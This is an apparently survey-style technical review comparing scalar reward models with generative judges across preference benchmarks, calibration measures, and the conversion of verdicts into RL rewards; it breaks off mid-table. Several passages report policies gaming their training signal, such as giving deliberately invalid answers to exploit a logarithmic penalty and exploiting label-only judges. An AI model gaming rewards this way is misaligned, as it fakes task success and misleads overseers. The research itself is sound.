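Researchers usually compare scoring models on a fixed set of prompts, each with two or more responses and a label for the best one. A scorer's accuracy is the share of prompts on which it prefers the labelled response. RewardBench works this way, but it no longer separates the best models. Top scores exceed 95%, according to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), and in some of its mathematics questions the correct and incorrect solutions format their final answers differently, so a scorer can identify the correct one by its format.

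### What the newer tests measure

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts in six categories. About 70% of the prompts come from real conversations and had not appeared in earlier tests. Other researchers have published alternatives, including Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts.

| Test | What the scorer has to do | Source of the labels | Chance |
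|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Find the one correct response among four | Programs, majority votes, language models and manual checks | 25% |
| RM-Bench | Prefer a correct response to a flawed one, whatever their style | Deliberately inserted errors, checked by people | 50% |
| JudgeBench | Tell correct from incorrect responses on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code | Correctness | 50% |
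| PPE, human preference | Predict which chatbot answer a user preferred | Users of Chatbot Arena | 50% |
| PPE, correctness | Tell correct from incorrect answers to questions from five existing benchmarks | Known answers | 50% per pair |
| RMB | Predict preferences across 49 real-world scenarios | A language model | 50% per pair |

PPE's correctness part and RMB also include tasks with more than two responses, where random guessing gives a different accuracy. Another exception is RewardBench 2's Ties category, which contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones.

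In RM-Bench, the flawed response may differ from the correct one by a single word. The responses come in three styles: concise, longer, and longer with formatting such as headings and lists. The correct response has the more elaborate style in easy pairs and the less elaborate style in hard pairs. A scorer that always preferred the more elaborate style would get all of the easy pairs right and none of the hard ones.

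Malik and colleagues tested 17 of their own scalar models on several of these benchmarks. Scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.96 with those on RM-Bench, 0.95 with those on the correctness part of PPE and 0.89 with those on its human preference part. The best model can still differ from one benchmark to another. Of the scalar models that Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained, the one that did best on RM-Bench scored well below another on JudgeBench.

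### The most closely matched comparisons

Four papers report training both a scalar model and a generative judge. The table shows what each comparison held constant. "Both responses" refers to whether the two scorers had equal access to both responses in one input.

| Comparison | Data | Base model | Size | Reasoning | Both responses | Scalar | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J and a pointwise scalar model, creative writing | Same | Same | Same | Different | Different | 69.4 | 72.4 |
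| Con-J and a pairwise scalar model, creative writing | Same | Same | Same | Different | Same | 69.2 | 72.4 |
| GRAM's label-only baseline, familiar data | Same | Same | Same | Same (none) | Different | 69.3 | 66.8 |
| GRAM's label-only baseline, RewardBench | Same | Same | Same | Same (none) | Different | 74.1 | 80.0 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, all data, RM-Bench | Same | Different | Different | Different | Probably different | 78.5 | 82.7 |
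| Omni-Reward, seven shared tasks | Different amounts | Different | Similar | Different | Different | 74.5 | 69.7 |

Ye and colleagues trained Con-J and both scalar models from Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Con-J led by about three points in creative writing, a statistically significant difference. It scored 85.0 in mathematics, against 84.8 for the pointwise scalar model, and 70.1 against 69.4 in code, but neither of these differences was significant. The training procedures still differed, because Con-J learned from several pairs of its own judgments for each pair of answers.

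Wang, Gan and colleagues tested their models on new pairs from the dataset that supplied their training examples, and on the less familiar questions in RewardBench. Their comparison is useful because the judge, a label-only baseline, uses neither reasoning nor GRAM's extra pre-training. The scalar model scored 2.5 points higher on the familiar pairs, and the judge scored higher on RewardBench. With only 1,000 familiar pairs, the 2.5-point gap could be chance, but their 3-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern, with the scalar model ahead by 3.0 points on the familiar pairs and behind by 6.0 on RewardBench.

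The full GRAM method, with pre-training and label smoothing, scored 70.4 on familiar data and 85.1 on RewardBench. It beat the scalar model's RewardBench score of 74.1 by 11 points, and the plain label-only judge accounts for 5.9 of those points. But 74.1 is a poor score for a scalar model on this test. The 70-billion-parameter models in *HelpSteer2-Preference* scored above 91, so better data and a larger model can matter more than the choice between a scalar model and a judge.

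Wang, Zeng and colleagues, at NVIDIA, collected about 40,000 comparisons from annotators with relevant expertise. They report best scores of 82.4 on RM-Bench and 73.7 on JudgeBench for scalar models, and 84.2 and 75.1 for judges. These are the highest scores on each test, and they come from models trained on different subsets of the data. Comparing models trained on the same subset gives a less regular picture:

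| Training data | RM-Bench, scalar | RM-Bench, judge | JudgeBench, scalar | JudgeBench, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subsets | 78.5 | 82.7 | 68.9 | 75.1 |
| English subsets | 79.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| Multilingual subset | 82.4 | 84.2 | 69.4 | 72.3 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 72.0 |

The judges' lead on RM-Bench comes from mathematics and code. With the multilingual data, the judge scored 91.9 against the scalar model's 82.4 in mathematics, and 74.7 against 66.8 in code. The scalar model scored higher on chat questions, at 86.2 against 77.2.

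The judge's base model may explain much of its lead in mathematics. The researchers first tried to train a judge from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the base of their scalar models, but failed. They concluded that the method needs a model that already reasons before it answers, and switched to Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1, which is smaller but had already been trained to reason. A scalar model trained from the same 49-billion-parameter base would have separated the effect of the base model from the effect of using a generative judge.

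Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared a scalar reward model with a generative judge in *Omni-Reward*, using responses that include images, video, audio and 3D objects. With ties excluded, their scalar model averaged 73.7% accuracy and their judge 69.7%. The scalar model was tested on nine tasks, but the judge was tested on only seven because it could not process audio. On those seven, the scalar model averaged 74.5%, which increases its lead from 4.0 to 4.8 percentage points.

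The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of output form, because the scalar model trained on 317,000 preference pairs and the judge on 10,000. The judge also started from a stronger base model, which scored 67.4% as a prompted judge before training, while the scalar model's base scored about 62% on the same seven tasks. Training therefore added about 2 points to the judge and 12 to the scalar model. With ties included, the scalar model had a further advantage, because the researchers chose the score gap that counts as a tie to maximize accuracy on the test.

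### Testing the explanations for a judge's advantage

One proposed explanation is that judges make better use of what the base model learned in pre-training. Ye and colleagues argue that because a scalar model's new output layer starts from random weights, training can more easily move the model away from that knowledge and toward biases in the preference data. Wang, Gan and colleagues similarly suggest that the Bradley–Terry loss makes overfitting more likely. GRAM's label-only baseline is the best test of this explanation because neither the judge nor the scalar model generates reasoning, and the result on unfamiliar data supports it. However, the judge was also given both responses together, so the test does not isolate the effect of the output layer.

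If losing pre-trained knowledge is the problem, a scalar model should improve when its training preserves that knowledge. Wang, Gan and colleagues tested this by adding an SFT loss to the scalar model's training, and their results give at best weak support for this explanation. The 8-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score rose from 74.1 to 77.4, more than half of the way to the label-only judge's score, but the 3-billion-parameter model's score fell from 72.8 to 71.2.

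Scalar models also retain a good deal of their base model's ability. Malik and colleagues trained scalar models from different base models on the same preference data. One that started from Llama 3.1 8B before any instruction training scored 64.9 on RewardBench 2, while one that started from the instruction-trained version scored 72.8. A scalar model based on Qwen 2.5 7B, whose instruction-trained version is strong in mathematics, scored 71.6 on the mathematics questions, slightly above a model based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

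Another explanation is that reasoning lets judges do more computation before giving a verdict. But a version of Con-J trained without rationales did about as well as the full version on unaltered mathematics questions. Ye and colleagues suggest that the answers already contained worked steps, so the judge gained little from writing its own. They did not report this comparison for creative writing, the only area where Con-J clearly beat the scalar model.

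Feng and colleagues' BTPO judge beat a scalar model, mainly in mathematics. Both models read one response at a time, so seeing both responses together cannot explain the judge's lead. The most likely cause is its written analysis, although the judge also used a "Yes" token instead of a scalar layer.

Repeated sampling tests one form of extra computation without changing the model or its training. Averaging the scores from 32 judgments raised the all-data judge in *HelpSteer3-Preference* from 82.7 to 84.0 on RM-Bench and from 75.1 to 78.6 on JudgeBench. More sampling can correct reasoning errors but is less likely to supply missing facts. The judge's score rose from 73.5 to 83.7 on JudgeBench's reasoning questions but fell slightly on its knowledge questions.

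A judge might also do better simply because it sees both answers. Ye and colleagues trained two scalar models that differ only in whether they read one answer or two. On familiar data, reading both made no visible difference to accuracy, which changed by −0.2 points in creative writing, −0.2 in mathematics and +0.2 in code. GRAM's judge gained its advantage on unfamiliar data, but none of these papers includes a pairwise scalar model in that experiment, which would have shown whether the second answer helps there.

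Better resistance to style does not seem to explain the judges' lead either. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, the multilingual scalar model scored 80.0 and the multilingual judge 75.1. Training data had a much larger effect than model type. A scalar model trained only on the code subset, whose annotators considered comments and coding style as well as correctness, scored 94.0 on easy pairs and 52.2 on hard ones, barely above chance. The English scalar model preferred a concise correct answer to a concise flawed one in 84.6% of cases, but in only 59.8% when the flawed answer was longer. For the multilingual one, the rate fell from 84.7% to 78.3%.

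### The strongest models of each kind

The best scorers differ in size, data and training, so a ranking of them shows what developers have achieved but not which design is better. The table gives selected results from the 2025 ranking by Malik and colleagues. LMUnit comes from the company Contextual AI, and Malik's team trained the last scalar model listed.

| Model | Kind | Date | Average | Mathematics | Precise instructions | Staying on topic |
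|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 2025 | 84.1 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 98.4 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Judge | 2025 | 82.1 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 96.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 2025 | 79.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Prompted judge | May 2025 | 76.5 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Scalar | 2025 | 76.1 | 69.9 | 41.9 | 86.5 |

An 8-billion-parameter scalar model led the ranking, ahead of a judge with nine times as many parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12 points higher than the scalar model in mathematics but 18 points lower at rejecting answers that stray from the question. The 18-point gap probably reflects training data. Malik and colleagues trained scalar models from one base model on two datasets. The model trained on an earlier Skywork collection scored 93.7 for staying on topic, and the model trained on the other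 dataset scored 71.3.

The ranking is already out of date for prompted judges, which improve whenever developers release a stronger general-purpose model. The 2026 studies covered here, such as Feng and colleagues' work on BTPO, compare matched smaller models under controlled conditions and do not establish which of the newest large systems is best.

### Pairwise tests, pointwise tests and self-preference

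Accuracy figures from pairwise and pointwise tests are not directly comparable, so 80% on RM-Bench and 80% on RewardBench 2 represent different levels of ability. A scorer that prefers the correct response in 80% of pairs would pick it out from three wrong ones only 0.8³, or about 51%, of the time if the three comparisons were independent. They are not independent, because a correct response that gets an unusually high score tends to beat all three wrong ones, so the real figure would usually fall between 51% and 80%.

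A judge's results can also depend on how a researcher runs it. A pairwise judge may favour one position, and a pointwise judge that grades in whole numbers may give two responses the same grade. Malik and colleagues had generative models choose the best of four responses and, separately, rate each response on its own, then reported the better score. This slightly favours the generative judges, because scalar models had only one attempt. *RLBFF* (2025) describes another common practice, running each outside judge with the prompt and settings its developers recommend. This is fair to each model, but it means that different models receive different inputs.

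Scoring models can also favour outputs from their own base model. Wang, Zeng and colleagues describe GPT-4 as having a known bias towards its own responses and those of models trained to respond similarly. In RewardBench 2, which uses responses from 20 models, this bias would raise a judge's accuracy when its base model wrote the correct response and lower it when its base model wrote a wrong one. RM-Bench largely avoids the problem on chat questions, because GPT-4o wrote the correct responses and the flawed ones are altered versions of them.

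A scalar model could inherit the same preference from its base model, but the evidence about GPT-4 comes from a prompted judge and does not show that this happens. Comparisons that change both the base model and the output form, such as those in *HelpSteer3-Preference* and *Omni-Reward*, may partly reflect this preference.

### How well accuracy predicts results in use

Test accuracy is a good guide to how well a reward model performs at best-of-n selection. Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks, including mathematics, code and factual questions. They used each of 113 reward models to choose among the responses. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its choices was 0.87. The models covered a wide range of scores, which tends to raise a correlation, so the test may be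 less useful for choosing between two models near the top.

Accuracy predicts reinforcement learning results much less well. The same researchers used 17 scalar models to train the Tulu policy with PPO. The policy initially averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO on the same preferences averaged 60.3. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies of about the same quality, close to the DPO version.

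Some of the most accurate reward models produced much worse policies. Performance dropped when the reward model started from a different version of Llama than the policy did, even though both versions came from the same original model. It also dropped when the reward model and the policy were trained on different sets of prompts. Sharing a base model can therefore help in reinforcement learning, although it can bias a judge in an evaluation. Malik and colleagues found that scores on other benchmarks were also only weakly linked to PPO results, so they advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model and data.

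Wang, Zeng and colleagues found an even less orderly relationship when they trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct against three scalar models. They used RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Policy on Arena Hard | Policy on WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
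| None (starting policy) | – | – | 62.4 | 52.5 |
| Multilingual | 82.4 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 55.5 |
| English | 79.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 | 60.0 |
| Earlier Nemotron model | 70.7 | 66.9 | 80.7 | 58.9 |

The reward model with the highest RM-Bench score produced the weakest of the three trained policies. The reward model that produced the strongest policy scored highest on JudgeBench, but the other two scored in the reverse order of their policies. These mismatches may be partly because each policy trained on prompts from its own reward model's dataset, so the multilingual policy's prompts covered a different mix of languages and tasks. Length also affected the English reward model's scores more, which would help its policy if the graders of the final answers also preferred longer responses.

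Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Malik and colleagues cite a finding by Razin and colleagues that a reward model's usefulness in reinforcement learning depends partly on how much its scores vary across the policy's responses to the same prompt.

These two reinforcement learning experiments used only scalar reward models. A judge's lead of two to six points on a fixed test is weak evidence that the judge would train a better policy, because larger differences had no visible effect on the PPO policies. Agreement with a gold judge is also weak evidence, since some policies learned to exploit label-only judges.

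## Whether scores can be read as probabilities

Accuracy on a fixed test and best-of-n selection depend only on how the scorer ranks the responses. Other uses require an estimate of how reliable each verdict is. A developer might send doubtful cases to a human reader, or discard every training example whose answer has less than an 80% chance of being correct. Both require a calibrated scorer, one whose stated probabilities match the observed frequencies.

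### Measuring calibration

Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts with a probability of 0.9 each, and 75 of them are right. The judge is overconfident by 0.15. Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this comparison to all of a judge's verdicts. A researcher sorts the verdicts into bins by stated probability, often ten bins of width 0.1, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

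Here n_m is the number of verdicts in bin m, and N is the total. If the same judge also gives 100 verdicts at 0.6 and 58 are right, that bin has a gap of 0.02, and the ECE is 0.085. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that the ECE depends on where the bins begin and end. For preference probabilities, *RewardUQ* (2026) counts every pair in both orders, because a 0.9 chance that A wins is also a 0.1 chance that B wins.

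The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (q − c)², where q is the stated probability and c is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The 100 verdicts at 0.9, of which 75 were right, have a Brier score of 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.81 = 0.21. If the judge had given 0.75 each time, the score would have been 0.1875, the lowest possible when every verdict gets the same probability. A judge that gave 1 to the right verdicts and 0 to the wrong ones would score 0, so the Brier score also rewards a judge for telling the two apart.

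A model can rank answers perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose a scorer gives 0.99 to every correct answer and 0.95 to every wrong one, on a test where half the answers are correct. All its scores fall into the top bin. Their average is 0.97 and the accuracy is 0.5, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.47. A scorer that gave every answer 0.5 would have an ECE of zero on the same test but would be useless for choosing between answers.

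Training can produce this kind of empty calibration. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter policy answered questions, stated its confidence, and was rewarded only on the Brier score. It ended with an ECE of 0.005 and an accuracy of zero, because it gave wrong answers and correctly reported no confidence in them. A useful evaluation reports ECE alongside the Brier score or a measure of ranking. The usual ranking measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for random scores.

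### Scalar scores

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores implies a preference probability, which researchers can check against annotators' choices. Among pairs with a gap of 0.9, annotators should prefer the higher-scoring response about 71% of the time. Long training tends to make these probabilities too extreme, because widening the gaps keeps lowering the loss. Temperature scaling, which divides every gap by a constant fitted on held-out pairs, can correct this without changing the ranking. The corrected probability is still only the chance that annotators prefer one response to the other, and both may be wrong.

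A single score can't be read as a probability, because the training loss lets the level of scores differ from prompt to prompt. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) applied the logistic function to the scores that the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model gave single answers from the PPE benchmark. The resulting values implied a 90% chance of being correct where the true rate was 47%, and the expected calibration error was 0.455.

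*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer to such models. A common choice is Platt scaling, which replaces a score s with σ(a·s + b) and fits the two numbers a and b on labelled answers. Fitting them on 100 labels lowered the Skywork model's ECE to 0.073. Platt scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so it could not improve the model's AUROC of 0.708. It also uses the same b for every prompt, so it cannot remove an unknown constant that differs between prompts. That constant may account for part of the weak ranking, because each answer in this test came from a different question.

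### Verdict tokens without reasoning

A label-only judge returns a probability directly, but it can be overconfident. Training on hard labels contributes to this overconfidence, and soft labels can reduce it. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) reports that fine-tuning judges to match the whole distribution of human preferences significantly improved calibration and substantially reduced position bias.

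Agnihotri and Kapoor tested an untrained judge, Qwen3.8-27B, by asking it whether an answer was correct and reading the probabilities of the option letters. The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.094 on general knowledge questions to 0.211 on code. They then fitted Platt scaling on mathematics answers, which turned a stated probability of 0.9 into about 0.69. This correction lowered the ECE on mathematics from 0.133 to 0.062 but raised it in all four other subjects, including from 0.199 to 0.300 on instruction following. A developer who fits a correction on one kind of question therefore has to test it again on any other.

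Using the expected score instead of the most likely digit also gives better probabilities, because comparing the most likely digits can predict only a certain win, a certain loss or a tie. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports that, for GPT-4o without written reasoning, using the expected score reduced the squared error of the predictions from 0.118 to 0.102 on RewardBench and from 0.145 to 0.097 on the MT-Bench data of Zheng and colleagues. This error is equivalent to the Brier score when labels are 0 or 1.

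### Verdicts after written reasoning

When a judge reasons before its verdict, the verdict token's probability usually moves close to 0 or 1. If its analysis of the train question ends "so answer B has the wrong arrival time", the next token is almost certain, even if the judge could easily have written a different analysis. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* measured this effect using the average standard deviation of the verdict distribution, with the options rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On this scale, a 99% to 1% split between two options has a standard deviation of about 0.1.

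| Judge and task | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, choosing between two responses | 0.065 | 0.002 |
| GPT-4o, grading one response | 0.103 | 0.039 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing between two responses | 0.318 | 0.215 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, grading one response | 0.101 | 0.060 |

These results are for prompted judges on RewardBench, and the spread also narrowed in every case on MT-Bench. Even without reasoning, GPT-4o gave its choices very high probabilities, although about one in ten of those choices was wrong.

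*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found the same obstacle when testing whether a judge had considered a verdict it did not give. The judge's output format put its reasoning before the verdict, so the verdict token only copied a decision already stated in the text. Forcing the judge to answer with a single letter did not help. The most likely alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation marks and text fragments, while each of the other verdict letters had a probability below one in ten billion. A low probability on a verdict token is therefore poor evidence that the judge never considered that verdict.

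The judge's uncertainty appears instead in how its verdicts vary across separately sampled analyses. The overall probability of choosing A is an average over all the analyses the judge might write, like the average that BTPO uses as its score. After any one analysis the probability is close to 0 or 1, but the average can fall anywhere between them. If seven of ten analyses of the train question choose answer A, the estimate of P(A) is 0.7. This estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 0.14, and sampling ten analyses takes ten times as much compute as sampling one.

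Even a precise estimate would measure only how consistently the judge chooses A, not how likely it is to be right. If a judge makes the same arithmetic mistake in all ten analyses, they will all reach the same wrong answer. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) compared consistency with accuracy for reasoning judges, including the J1 judges that Whitehouse and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning. They also asked the judges to state their confidence in words or numbers. The table gives ECE on the correctness part of PPE.

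| Judge | Share of ten verdicts | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, prompted | 0.170 | 0.174 | 0.075 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.260 | 0.213 | 0.069 |
| Llama 70B, prompted | 0.208 | 0.131 | 0.025 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.144 | 0.074 | 0.018 |
| Qwen 32B, prompted | 0.145 | 0.108 | 0.028 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.130 | 0.105 | 0.039 |

The judges' vote shares differed from their true accuracy by 0.13 to 0.26 on average. Judge training increased this error for the smallest model and reduced it for the other two. On JudgeBench, the vote shares of the Llama judge shown were overconfident and those of the Qwen judge were underconfident, so no single correction would suit both. Stated confidence was generally too high, as *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) also reports.

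The last column shows the remedy that Radharapu and colleagues propose, a linear regression probe that uses the judge's hidden state at the last token to predict whether the verdict is right. They trained the probe with the Brier score as its loss and left the judge unchanged. The probe needs one analysis from the judge per question, which takes about a tenth of the computation of sampling ten analyses.

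The probe also had the lowest ECE for all six judges on JudgeBench, although it was trained only on PPE. On RewardBench it was underconfident, and its ECE for J1 Llama 8B was 0.190, compared with 0.007 for stated confidence. RewardBench is easy for these judges, so a judge that almost always states high confidence is usually right and has a low ECE there, but it may still be overconfident on a harder test.

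Resampling may also produce too little variation to expose mistakes. *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of computer-use tasks, reran the same judge on the same input with moderate randomness (a sampling temperature of 0.7) and found that only 6% to 9% of verdicts changed. Using several different judges added more information, and at least one of them was right in 99% of cases. Voting still did not improve the results, because a vote doesn't show which judge to trust.

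A developer with labelled examples could try to learn which combinations of verdicts to trust, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of judges. Seven judges that each answer yes or no can produce 128 patterns, more than 100 labelled examples could cover. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, compared a table with an entry for each pattern against simpler methods, such as a weighted average of the verdicts. The simpler methods had a lower squared error in 16 of 20 pairings of dataset and number of labels, and the difference was statistically clear in 11.

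### Ordinal Probabilistic Reward

Another approach builds uncertainty into the score. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reads one response and takes its rating probabilities from the rating tokens of the original output layer, so it is a generative judge that does not reason first. Its training data can still be ordinary preference pairs. For a chosen response c and a rejected response r, the loss is −log P, where P is the probability that an independently drawn rating of c is higher than one of r:

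P(c beats r) = Σ_s p_c(s) · P(rating of r < s)

Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 3. The model gives these ratings probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for answer A to the train question, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for answer B. A wins if it gets 2 and B gets 1, or if it gets 3 and B gets 1 or 2. The probability that A wins is therefore 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.63. B wins with a probability of 0.11, and the remaining 0.26 is a tie. The formula counts a tie as a failure for A, so 0.63 understates how often an annotator who had to choose would pick A. Splitting the ties equally would give 0.76.

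The Bradley–Terry model is a special case in which each response's quality follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail. The curve's shape is fixed, so the model can shift the curve toward higher or lower quality but cannot widen it for a response that people disagree about. The ordinal model can do both, and a wide distribution indicates doubt about the response's quality.

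The loss alone does not give the ratings an absolute meaning. It always falls as the chosen response moves towards the top of the scale and the rejected one towards the bottom, even when both are good. The developers therefore labelled some of the training data as good, normal or bad. Their method, Region Flooding Tuning, steers the probabilities towards the part of the scale that matches each label, while still separating the two responses within that part.

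With these labels, the 72-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four test sets rose from 73.1 to 73.8, while the 32-billion-parameter model's fell from 74.2 to 73.9. Both scored higher than the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM, which averaged 69.9, though they started from different base models. These figures measure ranking, so they don't show whether the probabilities match observed frequencies. The developers' evidence that the scores reflect absolute quality comes from a separate analysis of the score distribution.

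### Calibration as a reward

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to report its confidence accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a reward for policies that state a confidence q with each answer:

r = c − (q − c)²

If the policy has a probability p of being correct and reports p as its confidence, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer that is more likely to be correct therefore always earns more in expectation, and so does a more accurate report of confidence.

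A logarithmic penalty also favours accurate confidence reports, but when it is combined with a reward for correctness, a deliberately wrong answer can earn more than a real attempt. At p = 0.3, an accurate report would earn 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. In a test on a simple choice task, the policy trained with the logarithmic penalty learned to give an invalid answer almost every time, with an accuracy of zero and an ECE of 0.00. The Brier version reached an accuracy of 34.4% with an ECE of 0.02. A judge could similarly learn to give malformed verdicts if they counted merely as wrong, which is a reason to penalise malformed output separately.

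Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, used what they call a calibration reward to train a judge at the Indian company Gnani.AI. The judge started from Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B. It reads two responses, reasons, rates the helpfulness of each and then places the pair on a scale of relative preference. Its GRPO reward has these parts:

| Part of the reward | Value |
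|---|---|
| Prefers the correct response | +4 |
| Distance from the labelled preference and ratings | −1.2·H(d_r) − 0.6·[H(d_1) + H(d_2)] |
| Ratings contradict the preference | −0.5 |
| Malformed output | −8 |

Here d_r is the error in the relative preference, and d_1 and d_2 are the errors in the two ratings. H is the Huber loss, which is half the squared error for small errors and linear for larger ones. A judge that prefers the right response but is one point off on the labelled preference and on one of the ratings receives 4 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 3.1.

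The distance term was useful because in 78% of groups all the sampled judgments favoured the same response, so a reward for correct verdicts alone would have provided no training signal. The researchers also stopped dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, because the division would have turned tiny differences in distance into large updates.

A further adjustment pushed the judge toward choosing each point on the preference scale about as often as it appeared in the labels. The share of verdicts that would have to change for the two distributions to match fell from 32.7% to 8.3%, with no loss of accuracy. Individual verdicts can still be unreliable, because a judge could match the labels' overall distribution while assigning points to the wrong pairs.

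"Calibration" in this work means closeness to labelled scores, so it does not measure how often a verdict will be right. Another language model, Gemini Flash, labelled the Indian-language data, which made up 72% of the training examples. The company has not released the judge or validated it against human preferences in those languages.

### Calibrated Decision Rewards

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested whether a scorer stays calibrated while a policy trains against it. A fixed test cannot measure this, because training changes the answers being scored. Their scorer, FxAI-DM, is built from Qwen3.8-27B with a new output layer that returns a probability for each of up to 255 named options without generating text. For the reward, it receives a problem and a response, and the options are "correct" and "incorrect". They averaged the result over both orders of the options, applied Platt scaling fitted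 on 1,024 mathematics answers from other models, and then froze the scorer.

They used it to train a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems with GRPO. For comparison, they trained another copy of the policy with rewards from Qwen3.8-27B itself, computed from the probabilities it assigned to the option letters. This softmax judge used the same prompt, averaging and calibration procedure. A program checked all 25,600 answers in each run against the known solutions.

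| Measured during training | FxAI-DM | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |

Over the 100 training steps, FxAI-DM's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, and the softmax judge's stayed 0.09 to 0.13 below it. Neither scorer produced the inflated scores typical of reward hacking.

Halving the calibration error did not produce a clearly better policy. Accuracy on the MATH500 test rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with FxAI-DM and to 75.5% with the softmax judge, and the 1.3-point gap between them could be chance. Rewards based on the known answers gave 76.9%, and random rewards gave 72.8%. In 57% of groups, the eight sampled answers were all right or all wrong, so neither scorer could improve the policy much. In the other groups, GRPO depends mainly on whether correct answers score higher than wrong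 ones, and the two scorers differed much less on that than on calibration.

These results come from FuturixAI, the company that built FxAI-DM, and cover one run per reward with one small policy on mathematics. The researchers did not train a policy against a scalar reward model or a reasoning judge, but they compared FxAI-DM with the Skywork scalar model on fixed tests, giving every scorer 100 labels for calibration. The table shows Brier scores (lower is better), which are comparable only within a row because the tests have different formats.

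| Test | Skywork scalar model | FxAI-DM | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 0.079 | 0.160 | 0.219 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.153 | 0.214 | 0.215 |
| PPE, single answers | 0.217 | 0.184 | 0.222 |
| JudgeBench | 0.352 | 0.297 | 0.373 |

The scalar model performed clearly better on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, whose format resembles the preference pairs it was trained on. The differences in the table mostly reflect how well each scorer separates good answers from bad ones. After calibration, every ECE on these tests was between 0.02 and 0.08. A small set of labels therefore largely corrected the scalar model's calibration, at least on questions like those used to fit the correction.

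FxAI-DM also had difficulty with new kinds of questions. When the researchers trained a policy only on problems that it mostly failed, the average predicted probability of a correct answer was 0.28, while the true rate was 0.17. On code, answers that scored above 0.9 before calibration were right only 74% of the time. Refitting the calibration on 100 labelled code answers reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on code from 0.142 to 0.090.

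## Turning verdicts into rewards, and the cost of doing so

Reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward for every response the policy samples, but a pairwise judge only picks the better of two responses, so developers have to convert its verdicts into rewards.

### The RRC experiment

A common shortcut is to have the judge compare each response with one reference response and use the probability of the verdict token as the reward. In August 2026, *RRC* (ranking-based reward construction) reported that this shortcut loses most of a judge's advantage over a scalar reward model. It compared a scalar reward model and a reasoning judge, both trained from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the same 40,500 human preferences. The judge ranked responses significantly better than the scalar model on RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

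The researchers then used each scorer to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO, sampling eight responses per prompt. The judge's reference was the response the policy produces when it always picks the most likely token. The table shows how often the trained policies beat GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model decides the winner. The starting policy scored 27.4%.

| Source of the reward | 3B scorer | 8B scorer |
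|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 30.5 | 33.2 |
| Reasoning judge, token probability | 31.4 | 35.8 |
| Judge without reasoning, token probability | 32.4 | 35.1 |
| Reasoning judge, wins within the group | 36.4 | 38.7 |
| Reasoning judge, wins against eight fixed responses | 35.8 | 39.4 |

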